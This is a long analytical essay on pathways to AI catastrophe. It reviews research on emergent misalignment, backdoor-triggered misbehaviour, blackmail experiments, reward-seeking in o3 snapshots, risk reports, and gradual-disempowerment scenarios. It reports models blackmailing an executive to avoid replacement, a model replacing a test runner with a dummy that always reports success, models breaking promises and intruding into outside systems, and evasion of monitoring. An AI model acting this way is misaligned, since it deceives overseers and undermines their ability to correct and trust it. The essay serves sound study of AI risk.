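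Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect motives of this sort rather than long-term plots. It compares a schemer, which behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own goal later, with a fitness-seeker, which wants whatever training favours, such as high scores. Both have a single goal that applies everywhere, and training may favour that simplicity. But the schemer seeks high scores only as a means to its long-term goal, which takes extra reasoning. If that reasoning never changes what the schemer does in training, it may disappear. The argument is plausible for short tasks but weaker for projects that last months, where an AI might need long-term reasoning to do well.

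### Narrow training that changes a model's whole character

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley, Tan and colleagues described this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole and doesn't mention it.

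The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. But it also sometimes told users that AI should enslave humans, gave them dangerous advice or deceived them. The researchers picked out eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and judged about 20% of its answers misaligned. On a larger set they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions. After the same training, a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, gave misaligned answers to them about 5% of the time.

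Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. Insecure code alone therefore doesn't explain the change, which seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant that wrote it.

One explanation is that the model adopts a harmful character. As a rough illustration, suppose the model initially assigns a 99% probability to the assistant being helpful and 1% to it being malicious. A malicious assistant would hide a security hole half the time, and a helpful one only once in 1,000 times. After one training example with a hidden hole, the probability that the assistant is malicious rises to about 83%. But if the user in the example has asked for insecure code for a class, either character would supply it, so the probability of malice stays at 1%. Fine-tuning doesn't literally work like this,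 but it could have a similar effect.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found some support for this explanation inside the models. They identified a pattern of internal activity that is strong when a model reads the words of morally dubious characters, and found that it was also strong in misaligned models. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the misalignment.

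*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) favours another explanation, in which the narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training. One of the original experiments suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests, which weakened its safety training. It accepted many more such requests than the insecure-code model did, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

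The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

Models trained to cheat for a high score, which researchers call reward hacking, can also go on to misbehave in unrelated situations, according to evidence cited in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). In some of that work, researchers first trained the models on documents about the cheats. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* left this step out, so the models had to find the cheats themselves. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that ran the tests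 with a dummy that always reported success. Yet these models did not become egregiously misaligned. Cheating alone may therefore not be enough to give a model a bad character.

If narrow training can make a model's character broadly bad, it might also make it broadly good. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI are testing this by training models on realistic situations that call for truthfulness, fairness and a willingness to accept correction.

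#### How much harm such a character could do

A harmful character that appears only some of the time is more likely to cause isolated harmful acts than to carry out a long plot. Suppose the factory AI makes ten important decisions, and the character controls each one independently with a probability of 20%. The chance of at least one harmful decision is then 89%, but the chance that all ten are harmful, as a sustained campaign might require, is only about one in 10 million.

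Independence is a big assumption, because if the character lasted for a whole run once it appeared, a fifth of runs could end in a sustained campaign. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that saw insecure code only when the user's message contained a certain phrase. It often gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present, and did so less than 0.1% of the time otherwise. A developer who didn't know the phrase would probably have judged the model safe.

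The objection that destruction is self-defeating is weak when harmful motives serve no larger plan. A malicious character might damage the grid because that is what such a character would do, and lost output would deter it only if it cared about output.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

A model can also act harmfully without any unusual fine-tuning. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the researchers instructed the model to advance American interests. It then read emails showing that the company was turning to global aims, that an executive was about to replace it with an AI that had those aims, and that the executive was having an affair.

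With both the goal conflict and the threat, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers then tried the two pressures separately:

| Goal conflict | Threat of replacement | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Blackmailed the executive in 79 to 96% of runs, for the five models above |
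| Yes | No | Leaked secret documents to another company in some runs |
| No | Yes | Still blackmailed the executive in some runs, though many models did so less often |
| No | No | Neither blackmailed nor leaked |

These rows show that the models weren't simply blackmailing anyone whose secrets they found. We can't use them to tell whether the conflict or the threat has more effect, because the scenario with only a goal conflict tested for a different crime.

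#### Whether the blackmail served the model's goal

Blackmail made some sense as a means to the assigned goal when the successor would pursue a different aim. Suppose an outcome is worth 100 to the model if an AI that shares its goal stays in charge, and 0 otherwise. If blackmail works half the time, its expected value is 50, compared with 0 for accepting replacement.

In the scenario with a threat but no conflict, the researchers stated that the new model would have the same goal. Accepting replacement would then serve that goal at least as well as blackmail, and better if the company responded to blackmail by scrapping both AIs. Some models blackmailed the executive anyway. They may not have believed that the successor would share their goal. If they did believe it, they were either protecting themselves for no further purpose or writing what a threatened machine would do in a story.

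Even where the blackmail served the assigned goal, it is weak evidence of a coherent motive. The goal came from a few lines of instructions, and nothing suggests that the model would have kept it in its next conversation.

#### The criticism that the scenarios were contrived

Lynch and colleagues conceded that their scenarios were artificial. They put the affair and the threat side by side and left the model few other ways to act. They also knew of no such behaviour in real use. A model trained on a lot of fiction might treat a secret affair and an afternoon deadline as the start of a blackmail plot.

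Summerfield and colleagues (2025) make a broader complaint in *Lessons from a Chimp*, comparing research on scheming AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and used too few controls. The blackmail experiments had better controls, which showed that the models behaved well when both pressures were removed. But these controls can't show how often a real company would put a model in such a position.

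In one follow-up, Claude Opus 4 wrote down whether it thought the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7% when it concluded that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that the model misbehaved because it recognized the scenario as fictional. The model may also behave better when it suspects a test, which would make good test results less reassuring.

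A model that believes it is in a simulation can still do real damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

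People disagree about what these cases reveal about motives, though the intrusions happened whatever the explanation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company told Congress in a letter that the configuration mistake explained the cases better than misaligned goals did, and later walked the letter back.

Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the blackmail study, judges most of today's models "pretty well aligned" despite such results, but says he remains very worried about later ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*).

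### When training favours one motive over the rest

These harmful motives appear in some situations but not others. Reinforcement learning may make one motive much more consistent: the wish to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work.

This motive is hard to detect, because a model that wants to satisfy its grader and one that wants to help its users act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader. They wrote thousands of fake memos, articles and training manuals and fine-tuned two copies of a model on them. One copy learned, for example, that the grader likes one style of code and that users like another. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then measured

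gap = R(grader wants it, users don't) − R(users want it, grader doesn't)

where R is how often the model does the thing in question. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents had to describe two parties with opposite tastes. In early trials with only one party, models tended to assume that everyone else shared its tastes, so the researchers couldn't tell whom the model was trying to please. The researchers also preferred documents to a simple instruction, because a model might disbelieve the instruction or recognise it as a test.

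They checked the method on three versions of GPT-OSS, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

#### The results for o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader over each of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. How much the models favored one of those three over another changed comparatively little.

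Another test, this one of honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finished tasks and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Snapshot | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
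| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but its honesty depended much more on that belief. This makes its good behaviour unreliable once nobody is grading. The researchers saw the same pattern in a second test, where the model had to falsify a regulatory report to succeed.

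Models that other researchers had trained to cheat were also more sensitive to the grader. On one style of code, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for GPT-OSS, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

The o3 results may have other explanations, such as later snapshots being better at absorbing the documents, though Højmark and colleagues checked several and found none adequate. The increase was also smaller and less certain on ordinary programming exercises. Because the snapshots had no safety training, the results don't show how the released o3 behaves.

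Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model more attentive to its grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. Nobody has shown which difference between Olmo 3 and the original model explains the different results.

#### Why varied training might have this effect

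One candidate is the variety of training tasks. Suppose developers run 10,000 practice attempts. If every attempt uses the same kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can raise the score in all 10,000. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each specialised trick can help in only 100 attempts, while working out what the grader rewards can still help in all 10,000.

*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a toy model. In the model, the rarer grader-focused reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to take over. With enough variety, it can take over even if it is very rare at first.

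In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. If that is right, developers who vary the training to make a model more broadly capable may also give it a more consistent motive. The model could then have lower error incoherence, because it would fail in the same way wherever the grader rewarded something other than what the developers wanted.

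A wish to satisfy the grader is close to a coherent motive, but it doesn't aim at any particular outcome in the world. If the factory AI's grader checks output at the end of each shift, the AI might overload a transformer that will fail next month. An AI that wanted output itself would be more careful, because the failure would cut output badly, but one that cares only about its next score has no reason to avoid it.

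A model might also seek approval only to avoid retraining until it can pursue another goal. It would then have a coherent motive, and would stop pleasing graders once they could no longer affect what it wanted. Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish this model from one that wants approval for its own sake.

### Amodei's argument and the classic story

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that odd motives left by training could be dangerous enough even without the classic story of an AI seeking power. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

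Amodei argues that the classic account of why an AI would seek power treats a vague argument about incentives as proof. In that account, an AI learns from many different tasks that power is useful for nearly all of them, and so comes to seek power over people. The account also assumes that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, but the models Anthropic studies seem to have picked up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from their training text.

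That variety doesn't reassure him. An AI might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals. It might conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else, or develop a violent or paranoid personality. None of these would be a means to a further goal. Even a desire for power could be part of a character the AI had adopted rather than something it had reasoned its way to.

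However, Amodei thinks the existential danger comes from a combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor control. He doesn't claim that a scattered, forgetful AI would pose it. An AI that adopted a murderous character for one conversation might hurt someone, but to threaten humanity it would have to keep that character through a long campaign. His argument is therefore mostly a different account of where a coherent motive might come from, rather than a case that catastrophe doesn't need one.

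#### A reply from the classic side

Defenders of the classic story can reply that odd characters are a passing stage. Bensinger and colleagues, who first published their case almost a year before Amodei's essay, argue that companies want AI that pursues goals because such AI is economically useful. An AI that can run a business for years has to keep working towards an outcome and find ways around obstacles, whatever personality it shows in conversation. On this view, today's messy models are weak evidence about more capable ones, which will have been selected for getting results.

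In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026), a debate from November 2026, Rohan Subramani asked whether most of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI comes from systems that consistently have large unintended goals or from ones that have them only very rarely. He was inclined to think the risk would exceed 10% even if AIs behaved as intended on the vast majority of inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the risk comes from AIs with consistent goals. He accepted that rare lapses make such an outcome more likely, but guessed, without much confidence, that they less than double the chance.

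Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests how a rare lapse could have that effect. One copy of an AI might adopt an ambitious long-term goal by chance, or because someone gave it an unusually ambitious task. If this happened in one run in a million, a billion runs would include about 1,000 such cases. Nearly all of them might come to nothing, but it would take only one to pass the goal to other copies through shared memory or further training.

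Amodei better explains the behaviour researchers have seen so far. The models that blackmailed an executive, or praised the enslavement of humanity after learning to write bad code, don't look much like patient planners. But the classic side has the better argument about what a lasting takeover would require. The dispute affects what developers should do now. If the danger comes from a model's character, they can look for bad characters in today's models and train them out. If it comes from the demands of long-term work, a model with a pleasant character might still become dangerous as its tasks grow longer.

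### How far present safety depends on limited capability

An AI can be safe because it has no harmful motive or because it couldn't do much harm if it had one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies on both when it argues that the company's models pose little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. It makes different claims about different kinds:

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim |
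|---|---|
| Known | The expected harm is low |
| Unknown and severe, in most situations | It is very unlikely to exist, and its catastrophic harm is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it does |
| Unknown and severe, in some situations only | The expected harm is low, and catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated |

The known misalignment includes cheating on tasks, which Anthropic attributes to trying too hard to finish them rather than to a wish for power. For unknown motives, the argument relies on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skill to evade the tests and monitoring that would reveal such motives. If that claim is wrong, the lack of any observed severe motive is much weaker evidence that none exists. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations. It also acknowledges that some harmful motives that appear only in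 certain situations may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

That October, METR examined the argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

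The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's checks. METR had relied partly on a model's limited capabilities before, when it agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low.

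This kind of safety can disappear without any change in motive. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden motive that would lead it to attempt a catastrophe, and such an attempt would have a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The risk of catastrophe is then one in 10,000. If a later model is just as likely to have such a motive but would succeed half the time, the risk rises to 5%. To keep it at one in 10,000, the developers would have to show that the chance of such a motive had fallen to one in 5,000. METR's review suggests that Anthropic's methods couldn't yet support such a claim.

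## Catastrophes that no AI intends

Anthropic and METR were judging how likely a model is to attempt a catastrophe and succeed. AI could also contribute to a catastrophe that no AI attempts. How plausible this is depends heavily on whether we mean human extinction or a lesser catastrophe.

### Why extinction might need an aim

The best argument that extinction requires a motive comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. In 2025, three researchers there set out to describe how an AI could kill everyone, without asking whether it would try. One of them, Michael Vermeer, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they expected to find no conclusive threat, because people are so adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

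Vermeer and his colleagues considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. They concluded that even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive and might rebuild. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. Some communities would also isolate themselves once they saw what was happening. Some gases could make the whole planet too hot to live on, but someone would have to produce them on an industrial scale without being caught.

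The researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to get their help and avoid detection.

Vermeer writes that "None of our AI-initiated extinction scenarios could happen by accident." According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team still could not rule out extinction by disease. It also accepted that deliberately heating the planet could in principle kill everyone, though it wasn't clear what AI would add.

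A disaster is more likely to kill everyone if something deliberately hunts the survivors. Suppose a disaster leaves 1,000 isolated communities, each with only a 1% chance of lasting. If their chances are independent, the chance that all of them die out is about one in 23,000. If something hunts the survivors until each community has only a 0.01% chance, the chance that all of them die out rises to about 90%.

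This reasoning works well for a single disaster, even a huge one, but less well if every community depends on the same thing. If machines kept taking farmland everywhere, the last community would face the same shortage as the first, without anything having to seek it out. The RAND team also accepted that a collapse could leave survivors so vulnerable that the next catastrophe killed them. The first disaster could then contribute to extinction even if nobody had intended extinction.

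The argument doesn't show that lesser catastrophes need a motive. The RAND team says that AI could contribute to nuclear war if, for example, a government used AI models in its decisions about nuclear weapons. A model that misread a rival, as some did in Payne's games, might then help start a war unintentionally. Such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people without meeting RAND's standard for extinction.

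### Taking control before killing anyone

Critics of the RAND study replied that it had looked at the wrong stage of the danger. An advanced AI wouldn't have to use one of three known methods. It also wouldn't have to kill everyone to take control, because people who seize power seldom do. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI that gained control this way could then take as long as it liked to do anything else, including kill everyone.

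One reader objected that this unfairly changes the question, since RAND had deliberately asked only about extinction. The critics are still right that we can learn little from the study about the risk of a takeover, which might require far less killing. But the German army had a clear aim in 1940, and so does the AI in the critics' reply. The critics have shown that an AI with a motive might find extinction easier than RAND supposed, but not that extinction could happen without a motive.

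### A world in which nobody wants people dead

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, do describe extinction without an intent to kill. They define omnicide as an event that kills all or almost all humans, and they sort such events with a series of questions:

1. Was there an intent to kill behind the event? If not, it is unintentional.
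2. If there was, did a state have that intent?
3. If no state did, did another human institution, such as a company?
4. If no institution did, did an individual or a small group?
5. If no human did, the intent belonged to AI.

An event goes into the first category that fits, so if both a government and its AI wanted to kill, the event counts as the government's. Intending to kill only some people is enough, so a war between two countries that ended up killing nearly everyone would count as intentional. Only the last category requires an AI that wants to kill, but sorting events this way doesn't show how likely any of them are.

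Critch and Tsimerman illustrate the unintentional category with a story, which they present as a possibility to avoid rather than a forecast. Companies let language models handle their correspondence. Robots become common as helpers and friends, and some countries give them legal rights. Politicians promise to follow their AI advisers, and some AI systems later hold office themselves. From 2030, robots take over nearly all the remaining paid work and become the main buyers of goods and services. In a growing number of regions, using land for solar panels to power machines becomes more profitable than growing crops. Pollution that is harmless to machines also builds up. People protest, but they have little money or political power, and most of them eventually starve.

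The dates look too early, since humanoid robots still aren't very useful, but the loss of farmland doesn't depend on the dates. Suppose a hectare can either feed ten people or power machines. If a machine company will pay $5,000 a year for it, ten people can outbid the company by paying a little over $500 each. If the company will pay $50,000 because its machines have become more productive, each person needs a little over $5,000. People who have lost their wages may not have that much. The landowner accepts the higher offer and the company gets its electricity, though neither wants anyone to starve.

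The objection that destruction is self-defeating doesn't apply here, because the machines can already run the economy without people. An AI that had taken over the world might plan its industrial growth, but here no AI has to plan the outcome. Many AIs, companies and landowners could cause it by pursuing ordinary aims.

This story conflicts with RAND's conclusion less than it might seem to. An event that spared 800,000 people would count as omnicide for Critch and Tsimerman but not as extinction for RAND. RAND also studied sudden attacks and deliberate heating, not an economy that slowly stops feeding people. When some people in the story try to regain control by force, the machines kill them "as pests", but most of the deaths come from hunger and other side effects, so the story probably belongs in the unintentional category. It would be less plausible, though, if nobody were willing to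 use force against hungry people.

### From easy measures to automated companies

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work by Christiano and Critch and gives a fuller account of how people could lose control without any AI planning it.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano argued that AI will make us much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, which are often not quite what we want. Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year, and victims report 600 of them. An AI that manages the police could prevent 100 crimes, which would reduce reports to 540. Or it could make reporting so tedious that only 480 victims bother. If the city judges the AI by reported crime, the AI will make reporting tedious, and the city will look safer while still having 1,000 crimes a year.

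Christiano imagined the same thing happening in business, investment and lawmaking. People would improve the measures when they noticed a problem, but as society became more complex, they would need AI to do that too, and would have to judge that AI by some other measure. People might really get richer for a while, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. In this account, which he called "going out with a whimper", the AIs have goals, but none of them has to want power over people.

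He also described "going out with a bang", which does involve power-seeking. Training might produce AIs that want influence and behave well because that helps them get it. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack might cause some automated systems to fail, and the failures might spread until society couldn't recover. The AIs that wanted influence would no longer have a reason to cooperate.

The spreading failures wouldn't need a motive. Automated systems often go wrong in situations unlike those they trained on, and one system's failure can create such a situation for the next. These failures could be catastrophic by themselves. Christiano thinks they would differ from an ordinary accident because powerful AIs seeking influence would remain afterwards, and people probably couldn't get rid of them. In his account, this permanent loss of control does require a motive.

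Critch developed the idea of a disaster with no single culprit in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). An agent-agnostic process keeps going regardless of which people or machines take part. Critch's main example is competition. Suppose an automated factory needs steel, and a supplier run by people takes two days to agree on a price, while an automated one takes two seconds. The factory will usually choose the automated supplier, which will choose automated suppliers of its own for the same reason.

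Critch and Stuart Russell later used the term "production web" for a group of such companies that can supply one another with everything they need. These companies wouldn't need people as workers or customers, so they would have no commercial reason to protect them. In 2024, Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result, through causes such as pollution, resource depletion and war. He thought the last people would most likely die between 2040 and 2050. These estimates are his personal judgement about a future without precedent, so they don't establish how large the danger is.

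A critic of the production web asked how an aligned company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. If every company in the web served its owners, the owners should end up rich. This answers the claim that everyone would lose out, at least if the owners can still tell what their companies are doing and enforce their rights. It doesn't apply to people who own no shares. The owners might also suffer from pollution, because each company had a reason to pollute and no reason to stop.

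### How people could lose influence step by step

The objection that an AI wouldn't attack people it needs is about the choices of a single AI. Kulveit and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole societies. They argue that economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also can't work without people, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. We may overlook this second reason because we have never lived in a society that could function without us.

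If AI replaced people in most kinds of work, both protections would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen in three areas.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and workers have received about 60% of output for over a century. Companies therefore mostly use people's labour to make things that people want. A company that kept people in charge might lose business to one that let AI make faster decisions. If wages disappeared, companies would lose much of the spending from which they learn what people want. Young people might also stop learning skills that they expected AI to replace, which would make it harder to go back to relying on people.

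Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, so they tend to be less answerable to them. AI companies could provide revenue in a similar way. Automated police and soldiers would also remove a limit on rulers, who have always had to worry that the people carrying out their orders might refuse.

An ideology that kills most of its followers usually dies with them, which limits how culture can change. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), culture could only change in ways that kept people economically productive, and so alive. If AIs could spread ideas to one another, a harmful ideology might survive without human followers.

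Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one of these systems to correct another could just shift the problem. If people lost their wages, for example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on a government that no longer relied on their work or taxes, and AI companies could use their wealth to influence that government. All of this could happen even if every AI followed its instructions exactly.

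#### Becoming less important, or unable to live

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their basic needs.

Suppose people run 90% of the economy, and their part grows by 2% a year. AI runs the other 10%, which grows by 20% a year. After 30 years, the part that people run would be 81% larger but would make up only about 6% of the economy. People would be better off in material terms, and official figures would look excellent, but people would have little say over what most of the economy was for.

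People might not survive if the larger part of the economy competed with them for land, energy and materials, as in the farmland example. Companies might also stop maintaining infrastructure that only people used. Food might become too expensive, while entertainment stayed cheap because machines could produce it easily. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to human extinction, because keeping people alive takes a lot of resources.

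Extinction would require much more to go wrong than relative disempowerment would. Machines would have to be able to run the whole economy, people would have to lose nearly all their income and political power, and everyone who still had power would have to be unwilling to set aside enough land and energy for people to survive. Even slight concern for people among those with power might save them, just as it might if a single AI had taken over.

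But slight concern might not be enough if it were scattered. If one company left a field to farmers out of kindness, another could buy the field for solar panels. Saving the farms would take a law that bound everyone or someone rich enough to outbid the machine companies. An outcome that nobody wants could therefore still happen, and changing one AI's motives might not prevent it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents.

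### Would people let it happen?

One objection is that people would notice and resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) accuses accounts of gradual catastrophe of assuming technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but Jedlička says they leave out the forces that would counteract these losses.

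People often organise against a technology that they expect to harm them. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than earlier workers were.

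Jedlička also doubts that the change would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government keeps tight control of its economy. People might therefore lose influence in some countries and keep it in others. If ten regions each had an independent 50% chance of keeping people in charge, the chance that all ten would fail would be about one in 1,000.

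These are good reasons to doubt that a smooth, worldwide decline is the most likely outcome, but weaker reasons to feel safe. The ten regions' chances wouldn't be independent, because a region that automated everything might grow rich enough to dominate the rest. Kulveit and colleagues expect this sort of pressure on any country that gives up the economic benefits of AI. Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

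Resistance to AI could also be dangerous. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI might cause a sudden break in society, and calls this a social singularity. People whose livelihoods depended on AI might fight those who had lost theirs. Such a conflict, driven by human motives, could be a catastrophe well before machines were able to replace everyone.

People might also be able to use AI to protect themselves. If AIs did what their users wanted, and most users wanted to keep their influence, AI advisers could warn them of threats to it and help them agree on laws. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest something similar, with AI delegates that argue for people's interests. This would be easier while a country's government still needed its citizens.

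### When a person supplies the motive

An AI with no long-term aim could also be dangerous if used by someone who has one. If an AI were excellent at hacking, persuasion and engineering but couldn't plan a campaign, a person who wanted power could make the plan, give the AI one task at a time and hide what it was doing. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, had no goals of its own. People spent years planning the attack and used the worm to carry it out.

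A catastrophe caused by people directing AIs could happen sooner than an attack by an AI with its own ambitions, because the AI would need skill but not a coherent motive. It might also be easier to stop, because the people involved would have to communicate and pay for things, and one person can direct only so many AIs.

RAND concluded that human extinction would require someone to seek it. That could be a person whose AI merely followed instructions. But most people who want power also want to live, and usually want people to rule over. Such a person might use AI to kill millions or to control a country permanently, but would have reason to stop before killing everyone.

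Recorded cyberattacks on power grids have been far smaller than even a catastrophe short of extinction. The week-long US blackout that GovAI studied would affect about 100 million people, while no recorded cyberattack on a grid has done more than roughly the equivalent of cutting off 70,000 people for a day.

GovAI found no single technical obstacle that AI would have to remove to make the larger attack possible. The main difficulty is organising many different skills against a large number of targets. An AI that let unskilled people overcome this difficulty would probably create worse dangers elsewhere. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but outside a war the risk of retaliation gives them strong reasons not to. GovAI therefore thinks attacks causing $10 billion of damage, which look considerably easier, might be a better guide to when AI developers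 should add safeguards.

The objection that destruction is self-defeating applies quite well to those states. A government that caused the blackout could expect to lose more than it gained, as the factory AI would. The objection applies less well to a small group with little to lose, and an AI that simply carried out the group's orders wouldn't weigh the losses.

### Repairs that cause failures

AI can also contribute to harm by being useful. This may have happened on a modest scale in November 2026, when several large computer systems failed within a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press story *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped takeoffs across the United States for more than four hours,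 the longest such stop in 25 years. Problems at JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency followed.

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer, and said the outage did not come from AI.

The NSA's outage may have been indirectly connected to AI. In October, AI had helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that websites around the world use, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had not come back up as expected after this patching. The agency said only that an internal network had gone offline during scheduled routine maintenance.

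If Clayton was right, AI helped find a real flaw, people had good reason to fix it quickly, and the repair took down a network. No person or AI in that chain had to want the outage or make a bad decision. Leaving the flaw alone might well have been worse, since attackers could have used it.

Haste can also make separate failures happen at the same time. Suppose 1,000 organisations install an urgent fix, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure. About ten will fail whether they install it over a year or in one week. But if all ten fail in the same week, they may need the same engineers, and some may depend on services that the others have stopped providing. The November failures were far from a catastrophe. To cause one, such failures would have to disrupt services that people can't live without for long, such as electricity and water, and last longer than people's supplies.
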